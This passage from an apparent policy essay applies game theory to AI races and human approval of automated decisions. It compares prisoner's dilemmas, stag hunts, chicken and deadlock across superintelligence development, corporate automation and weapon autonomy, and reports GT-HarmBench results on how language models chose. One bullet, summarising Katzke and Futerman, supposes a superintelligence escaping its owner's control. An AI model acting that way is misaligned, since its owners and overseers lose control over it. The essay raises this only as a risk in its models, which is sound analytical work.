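In the loss-of-control model, the right-hand side simplifies to (1 − q)W/(qD). The table gives its values for W = 1, D = 9 and R = 0.

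| q | T | S | P | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0.12 | −0.20 | −1.96 | −1.08 | Stag hunt, automation risk-dominant | 81% |
| 0.20 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | Stag hunt, restraint risk-dominant | 44% |

An actor that knows nothing about its rival might treat restraint and automation as equally likely. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better on that assumption, so restraint is risk-dominant when it requires less than 50% confidence that the rival will also show restraint. Here that means q must exceed 2W/(2W + D), or about 0.18. For q between 0.10 and 0.18, both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each would do better to automate if it thought its rival equally likely to do either. In a large population whose members meet at random, restraint can withstand a share of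 automators up to one minus the confidence threshold, a limit called the invasion barrier.

The formula applies to any stag hunt. In the first one given here (R = 4, S = −1, T = 3, P = 2), each side needs 75% confidence that the other will show restraint. In the example based on Banerjee and Wang's model, where firms can keep their teams of specialists or replace them with AI, each firm needs 60%. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that restraint is rational only if each side has "sufficient confidence" that the other is constrained as well. The threshold specifies how much confidence is sufficient. Wagman's proposed pact would build that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without requiring trust.

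Even a poor inspection can make a state confident enough to restrain. Suppose q is 0.12 and the state needs to be 81% sure that its rival restrains, but is only 70% sure. An inspection that never raises a false alarm, but misses half of all automators, finds no automation. By Bayes' rule, the state's confidence rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 82%, which is just enough.

Promises to restrain matter more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because an actor that believes its rival's promise has a reason to keep its own. But a promise is still weak evidence that an actor will restrain. At q = 0.12, an actor that has already decided to automate gets −0.20 if its rival restrains and −1.08 if it doesn't, so it also wants its rival to restrain and would make the same promise as an honest actor.

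The model sets the loss from being dominated equal to the gain from dominating. The essay correctly notes that dropping this assumption leaves q* unchanged, since a lone builder cannot lose the race. But the confidence threshold does change. If the loss is L instead of W, the gain from matching becomes (1 − q)(W + L)/2. With L = 5 and q = 0.20, each side needs to be 71% confident instead of 44%, and automation becomes risk-dominant again. A larger loss therefore cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual restraint much harder to reach.

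### From building superintelligence to removing approval

W, D and q mean something different when both sides already have the AI and are deciding only whether it may act without approval. W becomes the value of acting faster than a rival instead of world domination, and D becomes the damage from decisions an approver would have stopped instead of extinction. Both are usually far smaller, but their ratio could be higher or lower than before, so the 10% threshold does not carry over.

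The probability q becomes the extra chance of disaster from removing the approver. If approvers approve nearly everything, q is close to zero, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma however dangerous the AI is. In Anthropic's coding experiment, where the automated check did better than the human testers, q would be negative, and a large D would be a reason to automate.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a choice that is somewhat closer to this one. Their two countries both develop AI that can replace people in most cognitive tasks, and choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates,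 both pay a cost c. Accelerating alone therefore pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and otherwise the game is a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left-hand side is 2. At c = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 3 it is a stag hunt in which each country needs 67% confidence. Speed matters here as well as danger, because if accelerating barely improved a country's chance of coming first, x would be close to 0.5 and even a small c would remove the temptation.

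Abraham and colleagues' model and the loss-of-control model both assume that a second automator adds no risk. In the former, the cost is c whether one country accelerates or both do. In the latter, the first superintelligence to arrive can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. This assumption may be reasonable for superintelligence, but it is much less reasonable for human approval, because two armies that let software fire without approval run two systems, and either can fail while the other works.

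If each automator adds its own independent risk q, the chance of disaster when both automate is 1 − (1 − q)². T and S stay as they were, because they describe a single automator, but P falls and the gain from matching becomes

P − S = (1 − q)(W − qD).

This turns negative above q = W/D. With W = 1 and D = 9, that is 0.11, just above the 0.10 at which automating alone stops being advantageous. The stag hunt shrinks to the narrow range between these two values. Above that range, restraint is dominant, so neither side needs any confidence in the other. At q = 0.12, for example, P drops from −1.08 to −2.03, slightly below the −1.96 that an actor gets by restraining alone.

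*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts this in a reply to a reader, adding that the boundary depends on how likely the loser's AI is to cause disaster. Two automated systems may also share their faults. If two insurers license the same model, they might make the same mistake on the same day, and the second mistake would add little to the crisis the first had already caused. If a second automator adds only half as much risk as it would independently, restraint becomes dominant at q = 0.22, and the stag hunt covers a fairly wide range.

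The narrow range of risks that produces a stag hunt also depends on the loss from losing being no larger than the gain from winning. With L = 5 and two independent risks, the game is a stag hunt for risks from 0.10 to about 0.43. An insurer that could lose about as much as it could gain is therefore likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or to have no reason to automate at all. A state that fears defeat much more than it wants victory can be in a stag hunt over a wide range of risks, and has to worry about what its rival will do.

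### The case for mutual restraint

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit. The two claims depend on each other in a stag hunt, because restraint is a state's best reply only if it expects its rival to restrain too. Verification would be useful but not necessary if restraint were dominant, and verification alone would achieve no more than promises if automating were dominant.

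Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a fuller argument, also about superintelligence, in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers for a state that races.

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope that the war stays limited.
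- An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Only very rapid progress could produce such a lead, and rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- The few people in charge of such an AI would have overwhelming power at home, which could end the liberal democracy that a US project is supposed to protect.

All three lower the value of winning alone, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that T is less than R. They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their printed table swaps T and S, which would make cooperation dominant and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile, which fits their claim that verification "could be far from perfect"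 and still enable cooperation.

In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if it does not at 20%. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman observe that it would then build, and would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10%, which means 90% confidence in Chinese restraint. If it began 70% sure, a clean inspection would raise its confidence to 90% only if inspections caught about three-quarters of all violations. The difference between 11% and 90% comes mostly from how bad it is to fall behind. War and upheaval at home would add to the risk of racing, and if they raised the chance of ruin from 10% to 50%, the confidence needed would fall to 50%.

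Katzke and Futerman also write that the threshold falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. This holds in the loss-of-control model, where R − P equals qD and appears in the denominator of the threshold, but not in stag hunts generally. Subtracting 10 from both P and S in their table makes mutual racing far worse, yet the confidence needed is still 11%. If a state faces a danger whenever its rival races, whatever it does itself, that danger cancels out of the threshold, like the harm h in the earlier formulas.

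The argument's first assumption is a decisive advantage, so it applies to human approval only where removing approval would bring one. An insurer that drops its approvers does not invite an attack or put democracy at risk. Still, the choice to race to build AI and the choice to keep human approval affect each other. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would speed up military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that states losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launches. A race to build could thus raise f, the loss from falling behind, in the separate game over approval.

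### Breakout and retaliation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be stable in a tight race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that "breakout" is too easy, because a state months behind could be behind permanently, and that both the prize and the fear of a rival's breakout are too great.

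If T is less than R, a state that could break out of an agreement overnight would still lose by doing so. But the fear that Aschenbrenner describes is a real obstacle, because a rival's ability to break out unseen lowers a state's confidence that the rival will hold back, perhaps below the threshold. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other states could easily observe.

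An article on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation can bring both powers to transformative AI at about the same time and so preserve the balance between them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to support Aschenbrenner. In its model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state has none. The temptation to sprint peaks when the states are neck and neck.

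Their formulas nevertheless make a mutual pause between evenly matched states an equilibrium in some cases. When the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty, this happens once the loss from catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of the prize. If one state would win 80% of the time when both are equally cautious, the threshold rises to 3.1 times, because the state that is behind gains more from sprinting. Close rivals are the most likely to race when they give catastrophe little weight, but they also need the least concern about it to sustain a pause.

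Breakout is still as much of a problem for human approval, because an army or a firm can remove it with an order or a change of settings, without first building a data centre. Katzke and Futerman draw on arms control research which finds that treaties work best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and when it is not woven into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Otherwise inspectors either see too little to be sure or learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. They therefore consider a treaty on superintelligence feasible and one on AI in general unlikely to succeed. A treaty on human approval would face the same difficulty as one on AI in general, since a drone that waits for permission may look exactly like one that does not.

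Hunter Ash, in a 2026 social-media post also quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, objects that a state that refrains from building superintelligence cannot retaliate against one that builds it. States can own nuclear weapons without using them, and each holds back because the other could fire in return. With superintelligence, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." Ash therefore thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, agrees that mutual destruction no longer deters anyone in a strict winner-takes-all game, and concludes that states would have to restructure the game.

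The essay answers with a comparison to nuclear strikes. If two states both refrain from striking, they each get 0. If only one strikes first, it gets −2 because the other retaliates, and the other gets −5. If both strike, they get −4 each. This is a stag hunt, in which retaliation makes T less than R. In the loss-of-control model, the chance of disaster has the same effect and doesn't depend on what the rival does afterwards. Ash's 50% threshold is right only if disaster is no worse than victory is good. Ash has a stronger argument about the loss from being caught out, which raises the confidence each side needs but doesn't change q*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply instead that rivals would act before the project was complete.

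Ash's objection is weaker when the choice is whether to require human approval before weapons fire, because an army can own autonomous weapons without letting them fire freely. If a rival drops the requirement, the army can do the same within hours, which limits what the rival gains by going first. The exception is an attack so fast that it destroys the army's command before anyone can order the change.

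## Which game it is: disputed, unequal and misread payoffs

Abraham and colleagues put "prisoner's dilemma" in the title of their report on the race to general AI, while Katzke and Futerman call a very similar race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They disagree mainly about payoffs, which nobody has measured. In Abraham and colleagues' model, with the same prizes as before (10 for coming first and 2 for coming second) and a cost of 1.5 for accelerating, the type of game depends on the slower country's chance of still coming first. An analyst who estimates that chance at 30% finds a prisoner's dilemma, and one who estimates it at 32% finds a stag hunt.

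Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also uses an example about building superintelligence. Humanity's chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The world order that follows mutual restraint is worth something between one led by the country and one led by its rival. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that holding back can then easily be the best reply to a rival that holds back.

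Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, an order led by one's own side is worth 1, and an order led by the rival is worth v. Suppose also that the order after mutual restraint is worth the average of 1 and v. With Carlsmith's probabilities, rushing alone then yields 0.5 and mutual restraint yields 0.9(1 + v)/2, so mutual restraint is better only if v is above 1/9. A government that sees the rival's victory as no better than extinction is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. One that puts v at 0.2 is in a stag hunt, but if each side has an even chance of coming first when both rush, it needs to be 84% confident that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself. At v = 0.5 it needs to be only 46% confident. Two officials who accept all of Carlsmith's probabilities could still recommend opposite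 policies because they disagree about v.

### One risk, several games

*GT-HarmBench* shows that a description of a risk often fits several games. Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of harms that AI might cause. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, pick out those that involve strategic interaction between several actors, and it picked 604. It also marked which of six games could describe each of these risks, and chose an average of 3.01 games per risk.

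That average partly reflects the instructions, which told GPT-5.1 to be generous and said that several games might fit. But GPT-5.1 matched 501 of the 604 risks to the prisoner's dilemma and 485 to the stag hunt, the two games that matter most here, so at least 382 risks (63%) matched both. Most of the risk descriptions therefore left open whether an actor gains by defecting alone.

GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario for each match and graded the results. It kept 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 65% of the stag hunts, so the final counts (490 and 317 of 1,535 scenarios) are a poor guide to how common each game is. Two members of the research team classified 30 of the scenarios by hand and agreed on 26. This suggests that readers can recognise the game a story was written to convey, which is easier than establishing the payoffs of a real risk.

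One scenario closely resembles the choice between restraint and full automation. The chief strategy officer of one of two dominant AI platforms must choose between phasing in automation, with guarantees for human workers, and automating fully. Clients are asking whether the company will insist on keeping humans in the loop. If only this company phases in automation, its rival undercuts it and takes its clients, its worst outcome. If only this company automates fully, it dominates the market. If both automate fully, they earn short-term profits but cause mass unemployment, unrest and a high risk of emergency bans, leaving both worse off than if both had phased in automation.

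The scenario is partly about replacing workers, because job guarantees are different from human approval. It is still useful because a single assumption about the bans makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that without a ban the payoffs are those of the deadlock used earlier (R = 4, S = −1, T = 6, P = 5), and let b be the expected loss in payoff to each platform that a ban hits.

| When a ban follows | b below 1 | b from 1 to 2 | b from 2 to 6 | b above 6 |
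|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if both automate | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| If either automates | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

At b = 3, the platforms are in a prisoner's dilemma if regulators would tolerate one platform automating alone, and in a stag hunt if they would not. The strategy officer cannot look up the regulators' position, because they may not have decided yet.

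### How language models chose

Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 language models, the newest from late 2025. Each model read the two players' stories separately, without numerical payoffs, and recommended a move for each player. A pair of moves counted as a success if it maximised the players' total payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt means mutual cooperation. The average success rate was 0.47 in prisoner's dilemmas, 0.57 in stag hunts and 0.77 in chicken.

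Purely self-interested players would never cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but might well cooperate in a stag hunt, so the first two averages are surprisingly close. There are also large differences between models that the averages don't show.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.85 |
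| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Only Gemini 3 Flash showed the pattern the theory predicts for self-interested players who trust each other. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often where cooperation was against the player's own interest. They could evidently identify that interest, because their success rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell to zero when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs. The stories may have prompted them to consider harm to outsiders, which the payoffs leave out.

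The advisers were responding to invented stories, so the rates do not predict what a ministry or a company would do. They do illustrate why it is hard to infer the game from behaviour. An actor that shows restraint may be in a stag hunt, or it may be in a prisoner's dilemma and care about something the analyst left out.

When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the success rate in prisoner's dilemmas fell by another 13 points on average. The drop was largest for the most cooperative models. Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate fell by 44 points because many of its partners defected.

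### Rivals with different estimates

Real rivals may also see different payoffs. The loss-of-control model from the previous section, which is about building superintelligence, shows what happens when they disagree about the risk. With W = 1 and D = 9, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. Suppose one government, the optimist, puts this chance at 5% and the other, the pessimist, at 20%.

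The optimist expects to gain 0.50 by building alone and 0.95 by matching a rival that builds, so its dominant strategy is to build whatever its rival does. The pessimist would hold back if it were even 44% confident that its rival would too. But if it knows the optimist's estimate, it knows that the optimist will build. It then expects −1.80 from building and −2.60 from holding back, so the optimist's dominant strategy leads both to build.

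Both governments would still prefer mutual restraint, which each values at 0, to both building, which the optimist values at −0.45. An enforceable agreement would therefore suit both. If the pessimist offered concessions worth 0.6 on condition that the optimist held back, mutual restraint would become an equilibrium, and the pessimist would end up with −0.6 instead of −1.80. However, governments would then have a reason to appear less worried than they are.

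Carlsmith points out that some actors may not want an agreement even if it could be enforced. An actor that does not believe in the risk will race whatever others do, and if it also prefers a race to a general slowdown, the game is a deadlock for that actor.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes in a footnote that a strong actor can be in a deadlock even if it agrees with its rival about the risk. Suppose both sides put the chance of losing control at 5%, but one has an 80% chance of winning if both build. The stronger side then expects +0.12 from a race, slightly more than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint. The weaker side expects −1.02 and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

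A lead can also make restraint easier. Carlsmith describes "burning a lead", in which the actor in front slows down to work on safety without falling behind. While the lead lasts, that actor loses almost no position by holding back, so if automation is a net burden to it, it does better to hold back even if its rival has automated.

The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one is an optimist. If each independently has a 10% chance of being an optimist, the chance that at least one is rises from 19% with two rivals to 65% with ten.

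Disagreements about risk should be easier to settle when the decisions are routine, because errors can be counted. Insurers, for example, can have experts re-examine a sample of rejected claims. Crises are too rare for armies to measure how often autonomous weapons would escalate them, so an optimistic general may never see the evidence that would change their mind. Sometimes the optimistic side will be right because its software really is more reliable, and better evidence would then confirm that the two sides face different risks.

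### Misread preferences

Two rivals with stag hunt payoffs can still fail to restrain themselves if each wrongly thinks the other has different payoffs. The psychologist Scott Plous proposed this as an explanation of the nuclear arms race in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985). Plous surveyed US senators and a group standing in for Soviet political elites, and compared the results with political declarations from both countries. He concluded that the superpowers were probably in a "perceptual dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side preferred mutual disarmament to every other outcome, but believed that the other most wanted to be the only one armed.

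The mistake need not be large to make both sides automate. In the stag hunt with R = 4, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 2, each side needs to be at least 75% confident that the other will restrain for restraint to be worthwhile. Suppose both sides have these payoffs, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is in a prisoner's dilemma and will automate whatever happens. Neither can then be more than 70% confident, so both automate. Each then takes the other's automation as evidence that its suspicion was right.

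Plous's evidence has weaknesses. Politicians have reason to tell a researcher that they would welcome mutual disarmament, and people who stand in for Soviet leaders may not share their preferences. When Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups later answered questions about the superpowers, they more often described a prisoner's dilemma. But they were outsiders judging what the two governments wanted, and the theory holds that even those governments misjudged each other.

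*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, a second paper by Plous (1987), tested a strategy of matching the other player's moves against one that began with unconditional cooperation and then matched. Starting with cooperation helped more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, as the theory implies. The payoffs above suggest why. An actor that restrains alone gets −1 instead of 2, and one that wanted to be the only automator would have little reason to give up those 3 points. The sacrifice is therefore better evidence of its preferences than a promise. In a real prisoner's dilemma, the rival exploits the gesture even though it understands it.

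Some statements about AI fit Plous's pattern. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* holds that Washington and Beijing both understand the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects similar signs of worry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned the loss of control over AI in a speech. These examples concern very advanced AI, while the 2024 joint statement on nuclear launches concerns human approval itself. However, two states might agree to such a statement either because they had overcome a misperception or because neither ever wanted to automate launches.

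To establish a perceptual dilemma, researchers would have to ask each side how it ranks all four outcomes and how it thinks the other side ranks them. Speeches and declarations show that both sides are worried, which would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't provide those rankings.

Actors can also misjudge their own payoffs. In an article on war and misperception, the political scientist Jervis (1988) warns that leaders may regard policies as safe when they are very dangerous. AI developers may be making a similar mistake if Grace is right that going fast does not clearly benefit them. If an army underestimates how often its own drones will misfire, it may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it is in a stag hunt. Better tests of its own equipment would then do more to encourage restraint than talks with its rival.

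However, more information does not always help. *Information Hazards in AI Races* models competing developers and finds that when they learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close may cut corners on safety to win. Learning about a rival's preferences carries a similar risk. It helps two sides that wrongly suspected each other, but if one really does want to be the only automator, the other will abandon any restraint once it finds out.

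### Chicken and deadlock as serious candidates

GPT-5.1 matched 386 of the 604 strategic risks in *GT-HarmBench* to chicken, although public arguments about AI races usually use the prisoner's dilemma. As in the earlier example, losses that arise only when both sides automate can turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Two armies could suffer such losses if both let software return fire without approval, because one side's software might fire on a false alarm and the other's might fire back before anyone could intervene.

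In chicken, an actor gains by convincing its rival that it cannot back down, and full automation is one way to do this. An officer who must approve each strike might hesitate, and the rival can count on that. If an army visibly hands the decision to software first, its rival's best reply is restraint. With the chicken payoffs used earlier (R = 4, S = −1, T = 6, P = −2), the first army gets 6 and its rival gets −1. Each side therefore has an incentive to automate early and in public, whereas a state that breaks an arms agreement usually wants to hide it. If both hand over the decision at the same moment, both get −2.

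Reassurance can also do harm in chicken. Cobben and colleagues told six language models that the other side had either promised to give way or signed a binding contract to do so. The models often responded by pressing ahead. The share of games in which both sides pressed ahead and crashed rose from 6% to 26% after promises and 38% after contracts. In a stag hunt, the same assurance would be a reason to cooperate, so a diplomat who mistakes chicken for a stag hunt could make a collision more likely by passing on sincere promises.

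*GT-HarmBench* leaves out deadlock, which Cobben and colleagues treat as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma because swapping T and S turns one into the other. GPT-5.1 therefore had no label for a risk whose players prefer mutual automation, and may have classified some of these as prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting is also dominant. Deadlock plausibly describes any case where software makes fewer mistakes than its human approvers, as in Anthropic's coding experiment, or where approval costs firms more than the errors it prevents.

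Actors in a deadlock also have a reason to claim that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because "we would stop if they did" sounds better than "we prefer it this way". Offering an enforceable mutual limit would test the claim, and an actor's reactions to its rival's moves would help identify the other games.

| Game | Best reply to a rival that restrains | Best reply to a rival that automates | Response to an enforceable mutual limit |
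|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Automate | Automate | Accept |
| Stag hunt | Restrain | Automate | Accept |
| Chicken | Automate | Restrain | Accept, unless it expects the rival to back down |
| Deadlock | Automate | Automate | Refuse |

An actor might refuse a limit because it doubts that anyone can enforce it, so a refusal is good evidence of deadlock only if the inspections are credible. Going by the table, if some firms in an industry keep their approvers for years while close competitors do without them, the firms may be playing chicken. Unequal payoffs could also explain the difference, for example if some firms' customers care more about human approval.

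### When autonomy is a matter of degree

All these games give each player two moves, but real systems have many settings. A hospital might let software decide 20% of its cases without approval, or 60%. An army can give an officer an hour to veto each strike, or two seconds. Shneiderman's two-dimensional scheme would add more settings.

A game with only two moves, automating fully or not at all, is enough if each further step towards automation brings the same gain or loss as the last. An actor then chooses one extreme or the other, as in the layoff model without integration costs. But the two-move game can be misleading when the first steps are the easiest, as they often are, because an organisation can begin with the decisions that software handles best.

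Let a be the share of decisions that an actor leaves to AI without approval and b its rival's share, and suppose that the actor's payoff is

u(a, b) = a − 2a² + 2ab − 3b.

The first term is the benefit of automation, and the second is a cost that grows faster as the actor automates harder cases. The third makes automation more valuable the more the rival has automated, and the last is the harm that the rival's automation does. If each side can choose only 0 or 1, then R = 0, T = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. This is a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but each side needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will hold back for its own restraint to be worthwhile.

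If the sides can choose any share in between, the actor's best reply is

a = (1 + 2b)/4.

Against a fully restrained rival, a side does best by automating 25% of its decisions, which gains it 0.125. The rival's best reply to 25% is 37.5%, the best reply to that is about 44%, and the two sides approach 50%, where each gets −1. Mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, even though a side would never gain by jumping from no automation to full automation. Mutual full automation is no longer an equilibrium either, because each side would do better by keeping human approval for the hardest quarter of its decisions.

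One answer to the objection is to treat each type of decision as a separate game. A navy might be in a deadlock over automating supply routes and in a stag hunt over automating missile launches, so it can automate the routing and keep human approval for the launches. This works less well if automating one type of decision makes human approval harder to sustain for the next, perhaps because the remaining approvers can no longer keep up.

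Rivals can also reduce degrees of automation back to a choice between two moves by agreeing on a line, for instance that a human must approve every strike. If each responds to a single unapproved strike as it would to full automation, small steps towards automation no longer benefit either side, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium again in the example. A strict line can leave both sides worse off where partial automation does little harm. If the last term were 0.5b instead of 3b, both would gain by automating together, and the line would prevent that. Carlsmith makes a related point about AI development, where restraint can mean steering towards narrower or less autonomous systems as well as stopping.

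## Limits on weapon autonomy between rival states

Two rival armies could agree that a human must approve every strike. Such a rule is harder to keep in war than in business because an army that waits for an officer's approval may lose the battle, whereas waiting for a manager's signature mostly costs an insurer money.

### What speed is worth

The political scientist Michael Horowitz judges autonomous weapons by two features, their greater speed and the loss of human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. Armed forces want speed because a side that acts before its opponent has finished deciding can win quickly. But Horowitz warns in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can also mean losing faster.

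Altmann and Sauer (2017) warn in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that when two automated forces face each other, a false alarm can lead to an exchange of fire before any officer understands what is happening. Each side's software reacts to the other's within fractions of a second, much as trading programs have done in sudden stock-market crashes.

A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. In a crisis, being faster than the rival is worth 2 to an army, and being slower costs it 10. An automated force fires by mistake with probability a. If officers on the other side still approve each strike, they recognise the mistake and hold fire with probability k. Otherwise the two sides go to war, which costs each of them 100. If both sides are automated, either can make the first mistake and the other always fires back. Ignoring the small chance that both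 err at once, the payoffs are

R = 0, T = 2 − 100a(1 − k), S = −10 − 100a(1 − k), P = −200a,

and therefore

T − R = 2 − 100a(1 − k), P − S = 10 − 100a(1 + k).

| Chance of a mistake (a) | Mistakes the other side's officers catch (k) | T − R | P − S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | +1 | +7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 50% | −0.5 | +2.5 | Stag hunt |
| 8% | 50% | −2 | −2 | Harmony |
| 8% | 0% | −6 | +2 | Stag hunt |

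At a = 5%, an army loses by automating first, because the speed is worth 2 and the added risk of war takes away 2.5. It gains by matching an automated rival, because this raises its expected loss from accidental war by 7.5 but removes the loss of 10 from being slower. Keeping its officers is therefore the better choice only if it is at least 83% confident that the other army will keep its own.

The last row shows what happens when fighting becomes too fast for officers to recognise a mistake. An officer who cannot tell a false alarm from an attack fires back just as software would, so keeping that officer no longer prevents a war that the rival's software starts. Automating alone becomes less attractive because every mistake now leads to war, but automating in response to a rival's automation becomes more attractive. In this example, restraint had been the better choice whatever the rival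 did, but now it is better only if a state trusts its rival to show restraint too.

AI can also help officers catch mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that software that detects a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. An army that uses AI this way and still requires approval shows restraint and raises k. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

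Nobody knows the true value of a for future weapons. Horowitz expects armed forces to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, often after accidents, before their expectations match its performance. Too little trust can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War probably hurt their army by preferring muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. But an army that overestimates the chance of a mistake will also keep its officers in the loop longer than its real payoffs justify.

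Horowitz gives several reasons to expect armed forces to be cautious about autonomy, at least with nuclear weapons. They want their systems to work, they find AI hard to test for rare events, and their leaders want to control escalation themselves. In 2016 the general in charge of US bombers said of the planned B-21, "I like the man in the loop". Horowitz treats Russia as a large exception because of its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. He concedes that there is still too little evidence to say whether most states will be cautious.

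### A simulated cap on autonomy

Rival states can lose human control of their weapons without an arms race in the usual sense. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that military spending on AI is too small a share of defence budgets to count as an arms race, but he warns that competition could make combat too fast for people to control. An order that lets existing drones fire without approval costs almost nothing, so it would not show up in a defence budget.

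The simulation by Wilmes and van Waas defines an arms race by spending and models two imaginary nations. Nation A is the dominant power, with a larger economy, better technology and faster procurement. Nation B is poorer but growing faster. Each tracks the other's stock of autonomous systems, though it may misjudge the size by about 25%, and buys more if it thinks it is behind. The model represents A's stricter ethical standards as more operators per system and longer training.

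Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times, simulating 30 years in each run and varying quantities such as budgets, delays and staffing needs. They count a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rises by more than 50% within five years. The winner is the nation with the stronger autonomous fleet in the final year, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness.

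In one set of runs, both nations accept a cap at level five of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a human must approve each action. In another, nation A tries to hinder nation B's progress through information campaigns, export controls or the removal of its leading scientists, and in a third, B does the same to A. The last column of the table combines the published figures.

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | A wins if there is a race | A wins if there is no race | A wins overall |
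|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap on both nations | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| A hinders B | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Each hinders the other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

The cap makes races rarer, but A wins a smaller share of those that remain. Wilmes and van Waas explain that nations that cannot compete on the quality of their autonomy compete on numbers instead, and B can field more systems because it needs fewer operators for each. *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), the thesis behind the simulation, also uses this shift to explain why the cap does not reduce races "significantly". The later figures show a drop of about a quarter.

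The fall from 26% to 12% overstates how much the cap hurts A. Because there are fewer races, A's overall share of wins falls only from 40% to 38%. A also loses a race in a smaller share of all runs, 26% instead of 30%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, which are not equally likely, so they are not probabilities for real states.

Wilmes and van Waas introduced the cap at various points in the 30 years, and A won 12% of races each time. However, A's worst results came when the cap took effect after a nation had already passed level five.

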